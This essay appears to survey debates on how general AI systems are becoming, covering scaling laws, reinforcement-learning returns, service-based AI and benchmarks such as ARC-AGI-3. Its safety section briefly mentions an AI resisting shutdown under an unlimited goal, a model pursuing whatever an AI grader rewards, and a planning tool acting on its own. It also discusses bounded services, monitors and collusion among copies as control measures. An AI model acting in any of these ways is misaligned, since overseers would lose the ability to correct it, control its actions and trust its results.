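In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Ng writes that progress has taken more manual work since developers used nearly all the open text on the web. To make a model useful in a narrow area of finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text about it, then clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated environments for it to practise in. A typical person has read and practised far less but can handle a wider range of tasks.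 Ng expects both continued rapid progress and "many more years of hard work".

A task can be hard for models to practise even when the result is easy to check. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, asks why models have learned to use ordinary software more slowly than they learned to code, when it is easy to check whether an online order went through. Part of his answer is that practice also has to be easy to repeat. A thousand copies of a model can all work on the same bug, each with its own copy of the code, but Amazon would block them if they all tried the same checkout page. Developers therefore have to build imitations of Gmail, Slack and other common applications, which takes a lot of labour.

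On Ng's account, a model will stay weak in a field until somebody prepares data or practice for it. Patel says the companies instead expect training on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of different environments, to produce a general skill at solving problems. The companies could also have AI agents clean the data and build the imitation websites, which could speed up the process Ng describes without making it more general. The years of hard work might then shrink to months, even if Ng is right about how models gain skills.

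### Many services and no general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether anyone would need a general agent. He proposes a model called comprehensive AI services, in which AI consists of many systems that each perform a task for someone. He gives the example of a translation system, which could use broad knowledge of the world to translate better than any person without pursuing any goal beyond the translation.

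One of the services would develop new services. Suppose an insurer wants to assess flood damage from photographs. It could order a system from an AI development service, which would collect the data, train the system and test it. Each service would do a limited job, but together they would be general, because they could produce any skill that somebody asked for. Specialised tools could also automate AI research, so AI could improve very quickly without any agent rewriting itself. In Ng's account, by contrast, people do much of the work for each new field.

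Drexler expanded on this in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects. He compares AI to the organisations that sent spacecraft to the Moon, in which no single person understood everything. Several AI systems would propose competing plans and criticise one another's. People would choose a plan with advice from AI, and specialised systems would carry out the parts, each with a fixed budget and limited authority. Having to finish a job on time and within budget gives an AI a reason to use fewer resources, whereas an unlimited goal gives it a reason to gather more and to resist being switched off.

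Drexler is only partly right that AI has moved in this direction. The most advanced systems do now combine several components, as he says, but these are often copies of one very broad language model, each given a limited job. A company that has arranged such models into bounded services could rearrange them into an agent with a broad goal, probably without much new research. His account is therefore as much a recommendation about how to organise AI as a forecast.

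### Institutions and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI executives take the power seriously and ignore the bottlenecks, predicting, for example, a century of progress within a few years. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing the models down. Others point to the bottlenecks to protect existing jobs and institutions from change. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both seriously, and the three researchers have started a non-profit, STABL, to take that approach.

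Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply but want to know what would make trials faster, such as computer simulations or reformed regulators. Drexler is more optimistic and expects AI to get around many such obstacles, sometimes by bypassing inflexible organisations.

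An earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a reason for institutions to be slow. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

Kapoor and colleagues separately claim that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Naam reports something similar from inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that agents could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly than influential forecasts implied. Even if the claim about open-ended tasks turned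 out to be wrong, adoption could still be slow. If agents learned to do open-ended research next year, for example, hospitals might still take a decade to trust them.

Narayanan (2026) concludes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes François Chollet's stronger observation that AI cannot yet do any job from 2022 end to end, even a translator's, though Thompson also asks what happens if this outlook is wrong. Chollet's test is very strict, because a translation agency could dismiss half its staff while the other half checked the AI's work, and translation would still count as a job AI cannot do.

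The averages also hide large differences between users. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, Karpathy wrote in October 2026 that most professionals saw only a modest benefit from AI, while a small group could finish in weeks what used to take the best experts years. The people who build AI could see very fast change even while the economy as a whole changes slowly.

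### An accounting department with ten skills

Suppose a company automates its accounts with ten AI systems that its supplier trained separately. They read invoices, match them to payments, run payroll, approve expenses, calculate sales tax, check the ledger against the bank statement, chase late payers, forecast cash, write the monthly report and prepare for the audit. An ordinary program passes work from one system to the next.

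How well the systems do their usual work is little evidence of whether they are general as a group. Small errors compound, as in Aguirre's 20-step task. If each of ten systems gets its part of the month's accounts right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole set will be right only about 60% of the time. If the company adds a checker that catches and corrects four out of five errors, each part will be right 99% of the time and the whole set about 90%. The checker makes the accounts much more reliable but doesn't enable the department to do anything new.

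Unfamiliar work is a better test. The company might buy a foreign firm that pays a tax none of the ten systems has handled, or the manager might ask for something unrelated to accounting.

| Test | A bundle of skills | A joined-up accounting system | One general agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar foreign tax | Fails until someone adds an eleventh skill | Combines existing skills to work it out | Reads the rules and applies them |
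| Payroll system switched off | Payroll stops | Other systems cover part of the work | Works out payroll another way |
| A plan for moving offices | Fails | Fails | Produces a workable plan |

The joined-up system can do things that none of its parts can, but only in accounting, so it is more than a bundle of parts but not a general agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a group like this, in which one agent delegates, another finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. Together they can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Tomašev and colleagues would count a group as generally intelligent only if it routinely did what its members couldn't do alone across a wide enough range of mental work. If the accounting systems could also plan the office move and do many other unrelated jobs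 by passing work among themselves, they would be general as a group, even though none of them would be a general agent.

A single success on these tests proves little if the ten systems all started as the same language model, because one of them might plan the office move using what it learned in pretraining. A staff member might also quietly fix the foreign tax return, making the system look more general than it is. Tomašev and colleagues would still count, in a weaker sense, a group that hired people for narrow tasks, as long as the agents set the objectives and did the coordinating.

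The three forecasts also differ on the eleventh skill. If Ng is right, developers will spend weeks or months preparing examples of the foreign tax. If Drexler is right, the company will eventually be able to order the skill from an AI service, perhaps within a day, and at that point the bundle will be general for most practical purposes. Kapoor and colleagues would look at what happens once the skill is available, because the finance director, the auditor and the foreign tax office must all be willing to rely on it.

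### Whether limited systems can still be dangerous

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think general capability could first arise from many limited agents working together, which they call "patchwork AGI". Specialist agents are often cheaper than a leading model, so customers have a reason to use them. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. The change could be gradual, or it could be sudden if someone introduced a coordinating agent that was much better at dividing up work. Either way, people might not notice, since most safety methods test one model at a time.

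They would watch for groups of agents that solve increasingly complex tasks and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. They also propose keeping agents in controlled markets, away from the open internet and real financial systems, with people checking their outputs. Patchwork AGI is still a hypothesis, and they accept that connecting agents may stay expensive enough to delay it. Even as a hypothesis, it means that a developer cannot rule out general capability by finding that each of its agents is limited.

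A limited system may also gain autonomy. The independent writer Gwern Branwen considers "tool AIs", which give people information and leave the acting to them. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will replace these with agents, because a person who approves every step limits how fast the whole process can run:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ the person's share of the time

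If an accountant's checks take half the time it takes to close the monthly accounts, even an AI that does the rest instantly can only double the speed. The person may also stop being useful. In chess tournaments for teams of people and programs, the people added a lot at first, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run next. When researchers analyse a trial's results as they come in, they can often stop after a fraction of the cases that a trial of fixed size would need, and he expects similar gains in efficiency across AI. He also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting does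 not help. The proof relies on the fact that an agent can always choose only to answer questions, as a tool does.

The proof does not show that the advantage is large, and language models got most of their breadth from predicting a fixed body of data, without acting. The economic argument has held up better, since the leading companies now all work on agents. It is a strong objection to any plan in which a person approves every action, but a weaker one to Drexler's proposal, which already lets bounded systems act. Even so, it suggests that companies will keep widening the bounds. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on the same theme, describes one way this could happen. If a manager asks a planning tool for the best way to collect overdue bills with the company's resources, the best plan may be to let the tool contact the customers itself, since it is one of those resources.

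Expertise in software and AI research alone could be enough for serious harm. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports Karpathy's observation that OpenAI's free voice assistant fumbled very simple questions while its best coding model could find and exploit security holes. A criminal could use the coding model even if it lacked common sense about other subjects, such as car repairs. Institutions do not offer much protection here, because attackers do not wait for a regulator's approval and an AI company can use its own models for research without needing a hospital or a tax office to agree.

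The publication Understanding AI applied the same idea to Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The skill behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so the model might struggle to plan a wedding. But that skill seems close to the mathematical work that improves AI models, so a narrow system could help build a general one. The rejected research papers are evidence against an AI doing this by itself, though METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI can speed up research well before it can run a whole project.

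Uneven ability can itself be dangerous. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and that it tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would score highly. He calls this a "nightmare combination" for a model that may help to automate AI research. This is one reviewer's judgement, but if models gain skill where rewards can be checked, one would expect them to be much better at achieving goals than at understanding them.

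Drexler answers that bounded systems are easier to check and replace. In the accounting department, a second supplier's system could recalculate every tax return, and the company could replace a faulty payroll system without touching the other nine. A single agent that ran the whole department would be much harder to remove. Drexler also thinks that systems with opposing roles, such as a planner and its critics, are unlikely to collude, so the company can trust the result without trusting every system.

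This works only if the checkers differ from the systems they check. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents in a group may be copies of one model, which helps them coordinate. It probably also makes them miss the same errors. The checks also depend on a company choosing to use them. In his 2019 report, Drexler warns that the same services could empower bad actors and help somebody build a dangerous general agent, and those people could leave the checks out.

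## What more compute has bought so far

AI companies use compute for pretraining, for reinforcement learning, and for the thinking a model does each time someone uses it, though arguments about scaling often treat these as one. All three have made AI more capable, but the compute needed for a given improvement differs greatly among them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that companies mainly scaled pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and that reinforcement learning became a new focus in 2024, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

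### Pretraining

The returns to pretraining are the best understood. Researchers measure them by the model's loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions:

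L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. No model can get its loss below E, because even a perfect predictor cannot know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The paper's estimates are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

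Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data take 100 times as much compute. The formula then gives these results:

| Parameters | Tokens | Relative compute | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
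| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.06 | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the part of the loss that a better model could avoid, but the first such increase cuts the total loss by only about 6%. This is equivalent to going from a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens to a choice among 6.1, with a floor of 5.4. The last row would be hard to reach in practice because it needs 140 trillion tokens and, as Ng says, developers have already used nearly all the open text on the web.

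The formula does not predict which abilities a model will gain as its loss falls. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens test spelling, grammar or common facts. If one token in a million is the answer to a hard calculation, a model could learn to do that calculation with almost no change in its average loss. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly, because small gains in accuracy per step greatly improve the chance of finishing a long task correctly.

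In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of its models. OpenAI measures these losses on its own code, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics that staff had been giving its predecessors for more than a year. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects more major abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

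His figures also show that pretraining progress can slow for years and then pick up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times faster. OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term investment in both research and compute, so the faster fall is not due to compute alone.

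It is also unclear how much the faster fall in loss matters. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that improvement in the models' measured abilities has not sped up to the same extent. Pachocki argues that small falls in loss matter more as a model gets close to the lowest possible loss, but nobody knows what that is for OpenAI's code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

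### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI's models improved greatly while their pretraining loss stayed nearly flat. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares the losses with scores on an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

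| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's major attempt to improve its models through more pretraining, and it scored higher than GPT-4o. But o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored higher still despite a worse loss. Anthropic's models also improved with almost no change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140. The tests used different settings, so small differences in score mean little, but the settings can't easily explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

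Pachocki and Kaplan interpret such gains differently. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates the abilities and later training draws them out. Kaplan's comparison shows how much depends on the later training, whoever is right about where the abilities come from. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it previously could not do with any amount of thinking, which suggests that this training does more than save time.

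For a long time nobody had a formula for reinforcement learning like the one for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues tried to provide one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of computation on data-centre chips. They found that a model's success rate on test problems follows an S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, then a steep rise, then a plateau:

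success rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^s)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute needed to get the model halfway from its starting point to its ceiling, and s determines how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with s = 1. If it reaches the halfway point of 45% after 10,000 chip-hours, it will reach about 57% after 100,000. Continuing to a million chip-hours adds less than three points.

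Khatri and colleagues fit the curve to the early part of a run and predicted its later results fairly well, including for one run of 100,000 chip-hours. Different training recipes had different ceilings, and a recipe that did well with little compute sometimes did worse with a lot. Many technical choices changed only how quickly the model approached its ceiling. A larger model had a higher ceiling, so money spent on pretraining also affects what reinforcement learning can achieve.

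A ceiling of this kind is specific to one model, one training recipe and one set of problems. Running the same training for longer eventually achieves almost nothing, but a company can start again with a better model or harder problems, so the ceiling does not mean that reinforcement learning as a whole is about to stop working.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord estimated how much compute the leading companies needed for these gains. He used OpenAI's charts of its reasoning models' scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school pupils. On the o1 chart, giving the model 100 times more compute to answer questions raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times more training compute. The rate was roughly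 similar on a later chart for o3, where a 10,000-fold increase in training compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

Ord then made a much rougher comparison with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Other researchers had estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more thinking. Reinforcement learning has to increase by the square of that factor to produce the same gain, so matching one step would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

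| Where the extra compute goes | To raise an AIME score from 20% to 80% | To match one GPT step |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Not estimated | 100 times |
| Thinking time | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

One reason for the difference is that a model learns little from each reward. In pretraining, it gets a correction after every token, but on a coding task it may get a single pass or fail after 10,000 tokens of work.

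At first, companies could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute because they were doing so little of it. In Ord's example, a company that uses 1% as much compute for it as for pretraining can do ten times more while raising its total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that gains from small increases in total compute were nearly over and that companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

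That conclusion now looks too pessimistic, because models have improved a great deal since October 2025 and OpenAI's pretraining loss has started falling again. Epoch AI objected at the time that Ord had very few data points and that companies had probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since o1 and o3. His estimates may still describe what it would have taken to keep scaling the methods of 2024, but the companies changed their methods instead.

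### Thinking time

A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for the model's thinking with every question. A reasoning model thinks by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps take more computation. Ord found that longer thinking produced most of the gain when companies first turned ordinary language models into reasoning models. In one case the reasoning model could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which made each answer about 30 times as expensive.

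A hundredfold increase in thinking is therefore affordable for a few hard problems but too expensive for everyday use. If a model answers 20% of a set of questions correctly at one cent per question, then by Ord's rule, getting 80% right would cost about a dollar per question. A mathematician with one important problem could easily pay that, but a company handling a million customer queries a day would see its daily bill rise from $10,000 to $1 million.

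However, the price of any given level of performance falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that it falls five to ten times a year. Emberson and Roodman, cited by Genewein and colleagues, give a newer estimate of 13 times a year on average across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. At that rate, prices would fall enough in about 21 months to offset a hundredfold increase in thinking, bringing the dollar answer back down to a cent.

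Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. Prices also fall for reasons other than better AI, such as cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Genewein and colleagues more cautiously assume that the underlying cost of computation falls fourfold a year. Even at that rate, a job that takes $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

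The falling price makes it less likely that recent progress came only from ever more expensive thinking. Redwood Research checked this by limiting how much a model could cost to run. Even under the strictest limit, the length of task that AI can complete still doubled about every three months. The result might be too favourable if AI tends to succeed at the cheaper tasks of any given length.

Older AI abilities also quickly become available to people with little money. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. But a company that wants the best performance still has to pay for the newest model and the longest thinking time.

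### How much of the progress came from compute

Chinchilla improved on DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, with about the same amount of training compute, because DeepMind divided that compute better between model size and data. Gopher had four times as many parameters but learned from only 300 billion tokens. By the formula, its loss above the floor was about 0.30, compared with 0.25 for Chinchilla. Matching Chinchilla by scaling up Gopher's recipe would have taken about four times more compute.

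Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much such improvements contribute overall. To compare models evaluated on different tests, they first used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on that test. The estimated capabilities were 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

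They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the method, including the data. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. Ho and colleagues estimated an average k of 0.168 from families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used a single recipe at several sizes. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 0.39 to capability. Getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with compute alone would have taken roughly 500 times more compute.

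Better methods added about 0.3 a year to b, which is equivalent to needing about a sixth as much compute each year for the same capability. Genewein and colleagues say that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which by the same formula adds about 0.23. Together these come to 0.53 a year, close to the 0.55 by which the leading models improved. On these figures, methods account for a little over half of the progress and compute for the rest.

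The split is very uncertain. The Llama families gave quite different values of k, and the yearly saving in compute could be anything from none to fiftyfold. At the low end of their range, methods contributed about a fifth of the progress, and at the high end about nine-tenths. The estimate also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. The tests are weighted towards mathematics and reasoning, so the figures describe progress in those areas better than progress towards general intelligence.

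Byrnes's estimate of about 30% a year is much lower, but it covers only core algorithms. If his estimate and the one from Ho and colleagues are both roughly right, much of the gain in methods comes from better data and later training rather than from better ways for a network to learn.

Methods account for a larger share of the progress in Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records, Radar Digital reported. That is within or below Aguirre's range for models of early 2025, which were far less capable. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that some took far fewer, and that better algorithms produced a large part of recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

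Kaplan's figure covers most models, but the exceptions may matter. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the sudden jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to discoveries by its human researchers, but would not say what those discoveries were. The analysis suggests that Anthropic probably also used more training compute, and without the details outsiders cannot tell how much the discoveries and the compute each contributed.

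A change of method can also look like a permanent speed-up in progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three out of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noticed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress each roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. METR thinks AI's help with research caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, but nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply started large-scale reinforcement learning later. If it did, forecasts that treat the speed-up as the start of a feedback loop are too aggressive.

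### Where this leaves the argument about scaling

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives the usual defence of scaling: "Compute scaling is the key to AI progress." The case for scaling is stronger than it looks when progress is divided between compute and methods, because companies also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. McCandlish still considers scaling an important foundation for AI research, and both Anthropic and OpenAI keep spending much more on it each year.

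A company can use the Chinchilla formula to calculate fairly well what ten times more pretraining will do to its loss, but no such formula predicts what ten times more experiments will find. Anyone who extends the curve of past progress is therefore also assuming that researchers, or their AI systems, will keep finding improvements at the same rate. Because some progress comes from these discoveries, it is less vulnerable to shortages of chips and electricity. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, capabilities would still rise at more than half the recent speed if training compute stopped growing, as long as researchers had enough chips for their experiments.

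The leading AI companies have added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and better data to their original method, so "more compute on the same paradigm" describes their work poorly, and their results are little evidence of what larger models alone would have achieved. Critics who say that scaling alone will not produce general intelligence can point to GPT-4.5, which was outperformed by models that combined smaller changes in pretraining with a new kind of later training. But many of the researchers who doubted scaling in the AAAI survey may have been thinking of a plan that no leading company was following.

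LeCun and Silver make a stronger claim, that AI needs a different kind of model or a different source of knowledge. The importance of better methods does not by itself support that claim, because nearly all of these gains were in language models that start by imitating human data. The claim would have support if language models stopped improving while a rival method kept getting better with more compute, but the published figures show no sign of that so far.

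Byrnes expects the danger to come from small groups, so for him the fall in compute requirements matters more than the size of the largest data centres. If requirements keep falling sixfold a year, a training run that needs a large data centre today would need a thousandth as much compute in about four years. This trend applies only to abilities that somebody has already achieved, so it does not make his undiscovered algorithm more likely, but it weakens rules based on the size of a training run. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold in one such rule from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. At the same rate, better methods would cancel out that tenfold change in about 15 months.

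## Whether skill spreads beyond what was trained

The leading companies expect that training their models on tasks whose results can be checked will also make them better at unfamiliar tasks, while Andrew Ng expects each new field to need its own data or practice. Yann LeCun expects language models to keep failing at physical tasks that children can do, however good the models become at mathematics.

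Outsiders cannot test these predictions directly, because AI companies do not publish everything their models were trained on. A task that looks new to a researcher may closely resemble hundreds of tasks in the training data, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Scores that rise together

If skill spreads, a model that does well on one test should tend to do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected scores for about 100 public language models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and coding. They found that a single number per model, calculated from its scores, accounted for about 80% of the variation across all the tests, and three numbers accounted for about 97%. If the abilities were unrelated, each test would need its own number.

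In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI found a similar common factor across newer and harder tests. It also found a smaller pattern, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models did relatively well at agent tasks and relatively badly at images and mathematics.

These results do not show that learning one skill improves another. Most of the tests consist of short questions with definite answers, so they may partly measure the same thing. The big developers also prepare their models for many kinds of test at once, so scores could rise together even if training on one skill did nothing for the others.

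A single score can also hide large gaps between abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, based on a well-established psychological theory, and gives each up to ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. The totals are out of date, and weighting the abilities equally is arbitrary. The scores for individual abilities are more informative, because a system that was mediocre at everything could also score 57.

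Good test scores do not guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. The common factor clearly leaves out something that matters in a job, though this is one employer's judgement and a model can be very useful without meeting that standard.

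### How far apart the fields are

METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, mostly using software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended this measure to other fields by fitting the same kind of curve to published test scores.

| Field | Length of task completed half the time | Time for the length to double |
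|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

With a 50-fold gap, a model that can handle a 100-minute coding task can handle only a two-minute task on a desktop. Those two minutes would have to double between five and six times to reach 100, which would take about 23 months at four months per doubling. That fits METR's description of computer use as roughly two years behind. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) still put the gap at 40 to 100 times.

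METR found no field in which progress was clearly slowing. That fits the idea that skill spreads, but it also fits Ng's account, because developers were building practice tasks for computer use at the same time. Some of the gap may have little to do with intelligence. In one of the desktop tests, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its creators examined. The driving figure is weak evidence about language models, since Tesla trains its driving software separately.

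METR also warns that tests are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. They barely cover management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid jobs in the United States. So METR mostly compared fields where both sides would expect progress.

Even within software, a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks around that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with an even, general skill would have mixed results on more of them. METR also found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when the scoring was automatic. It now considers any measurement above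 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this method is no longer very useful for measuring the best models.

### Games without instructions

François Chollet's organisation, the ARC Prize, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks. It consists of 135 small games without instructions. A player has to try the controls to see what they do, work out the goal, and reach it in as few moves as possible. People with no preparation solved all 135, while the best AI model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

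The scoring makes such low figures easy to get. Each game has several levels, and the score for a completed level is:

level score = (person's moves ÷ AI's moves)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 moves to finish a level and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needs 100, it scores 1%, even though it finished the level. A model that scores below 1% overall may therefore have finished more than 1% of the levels.

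Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one series of runs, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it learned to win.

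This result depends on how a typical person is defined. The Decoder reported at the launch that the person's moves came from the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize later described the standard as the median among players who completed the level, which is easier to beat. Astra would probably still do well against the stricter standard because its margin is large, but the 96% would presumably be lower.

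The result also depends on what information the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. In a second setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long histories. The table compares each model's best published score with its score in the standard setup. The newer figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

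| Model | Best published score | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with its notes alone. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the setup with more memory is arguably a fairer comparison with them. The added memory made more difference than extra thinking did. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with its earlier reasoning kept and its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 in July. GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

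Neither setup contains advice about a particular game. Such advice can produce very good results that don't carry over to other games. The Decoder describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with human-written software, then 0% on an unfamiliar one.

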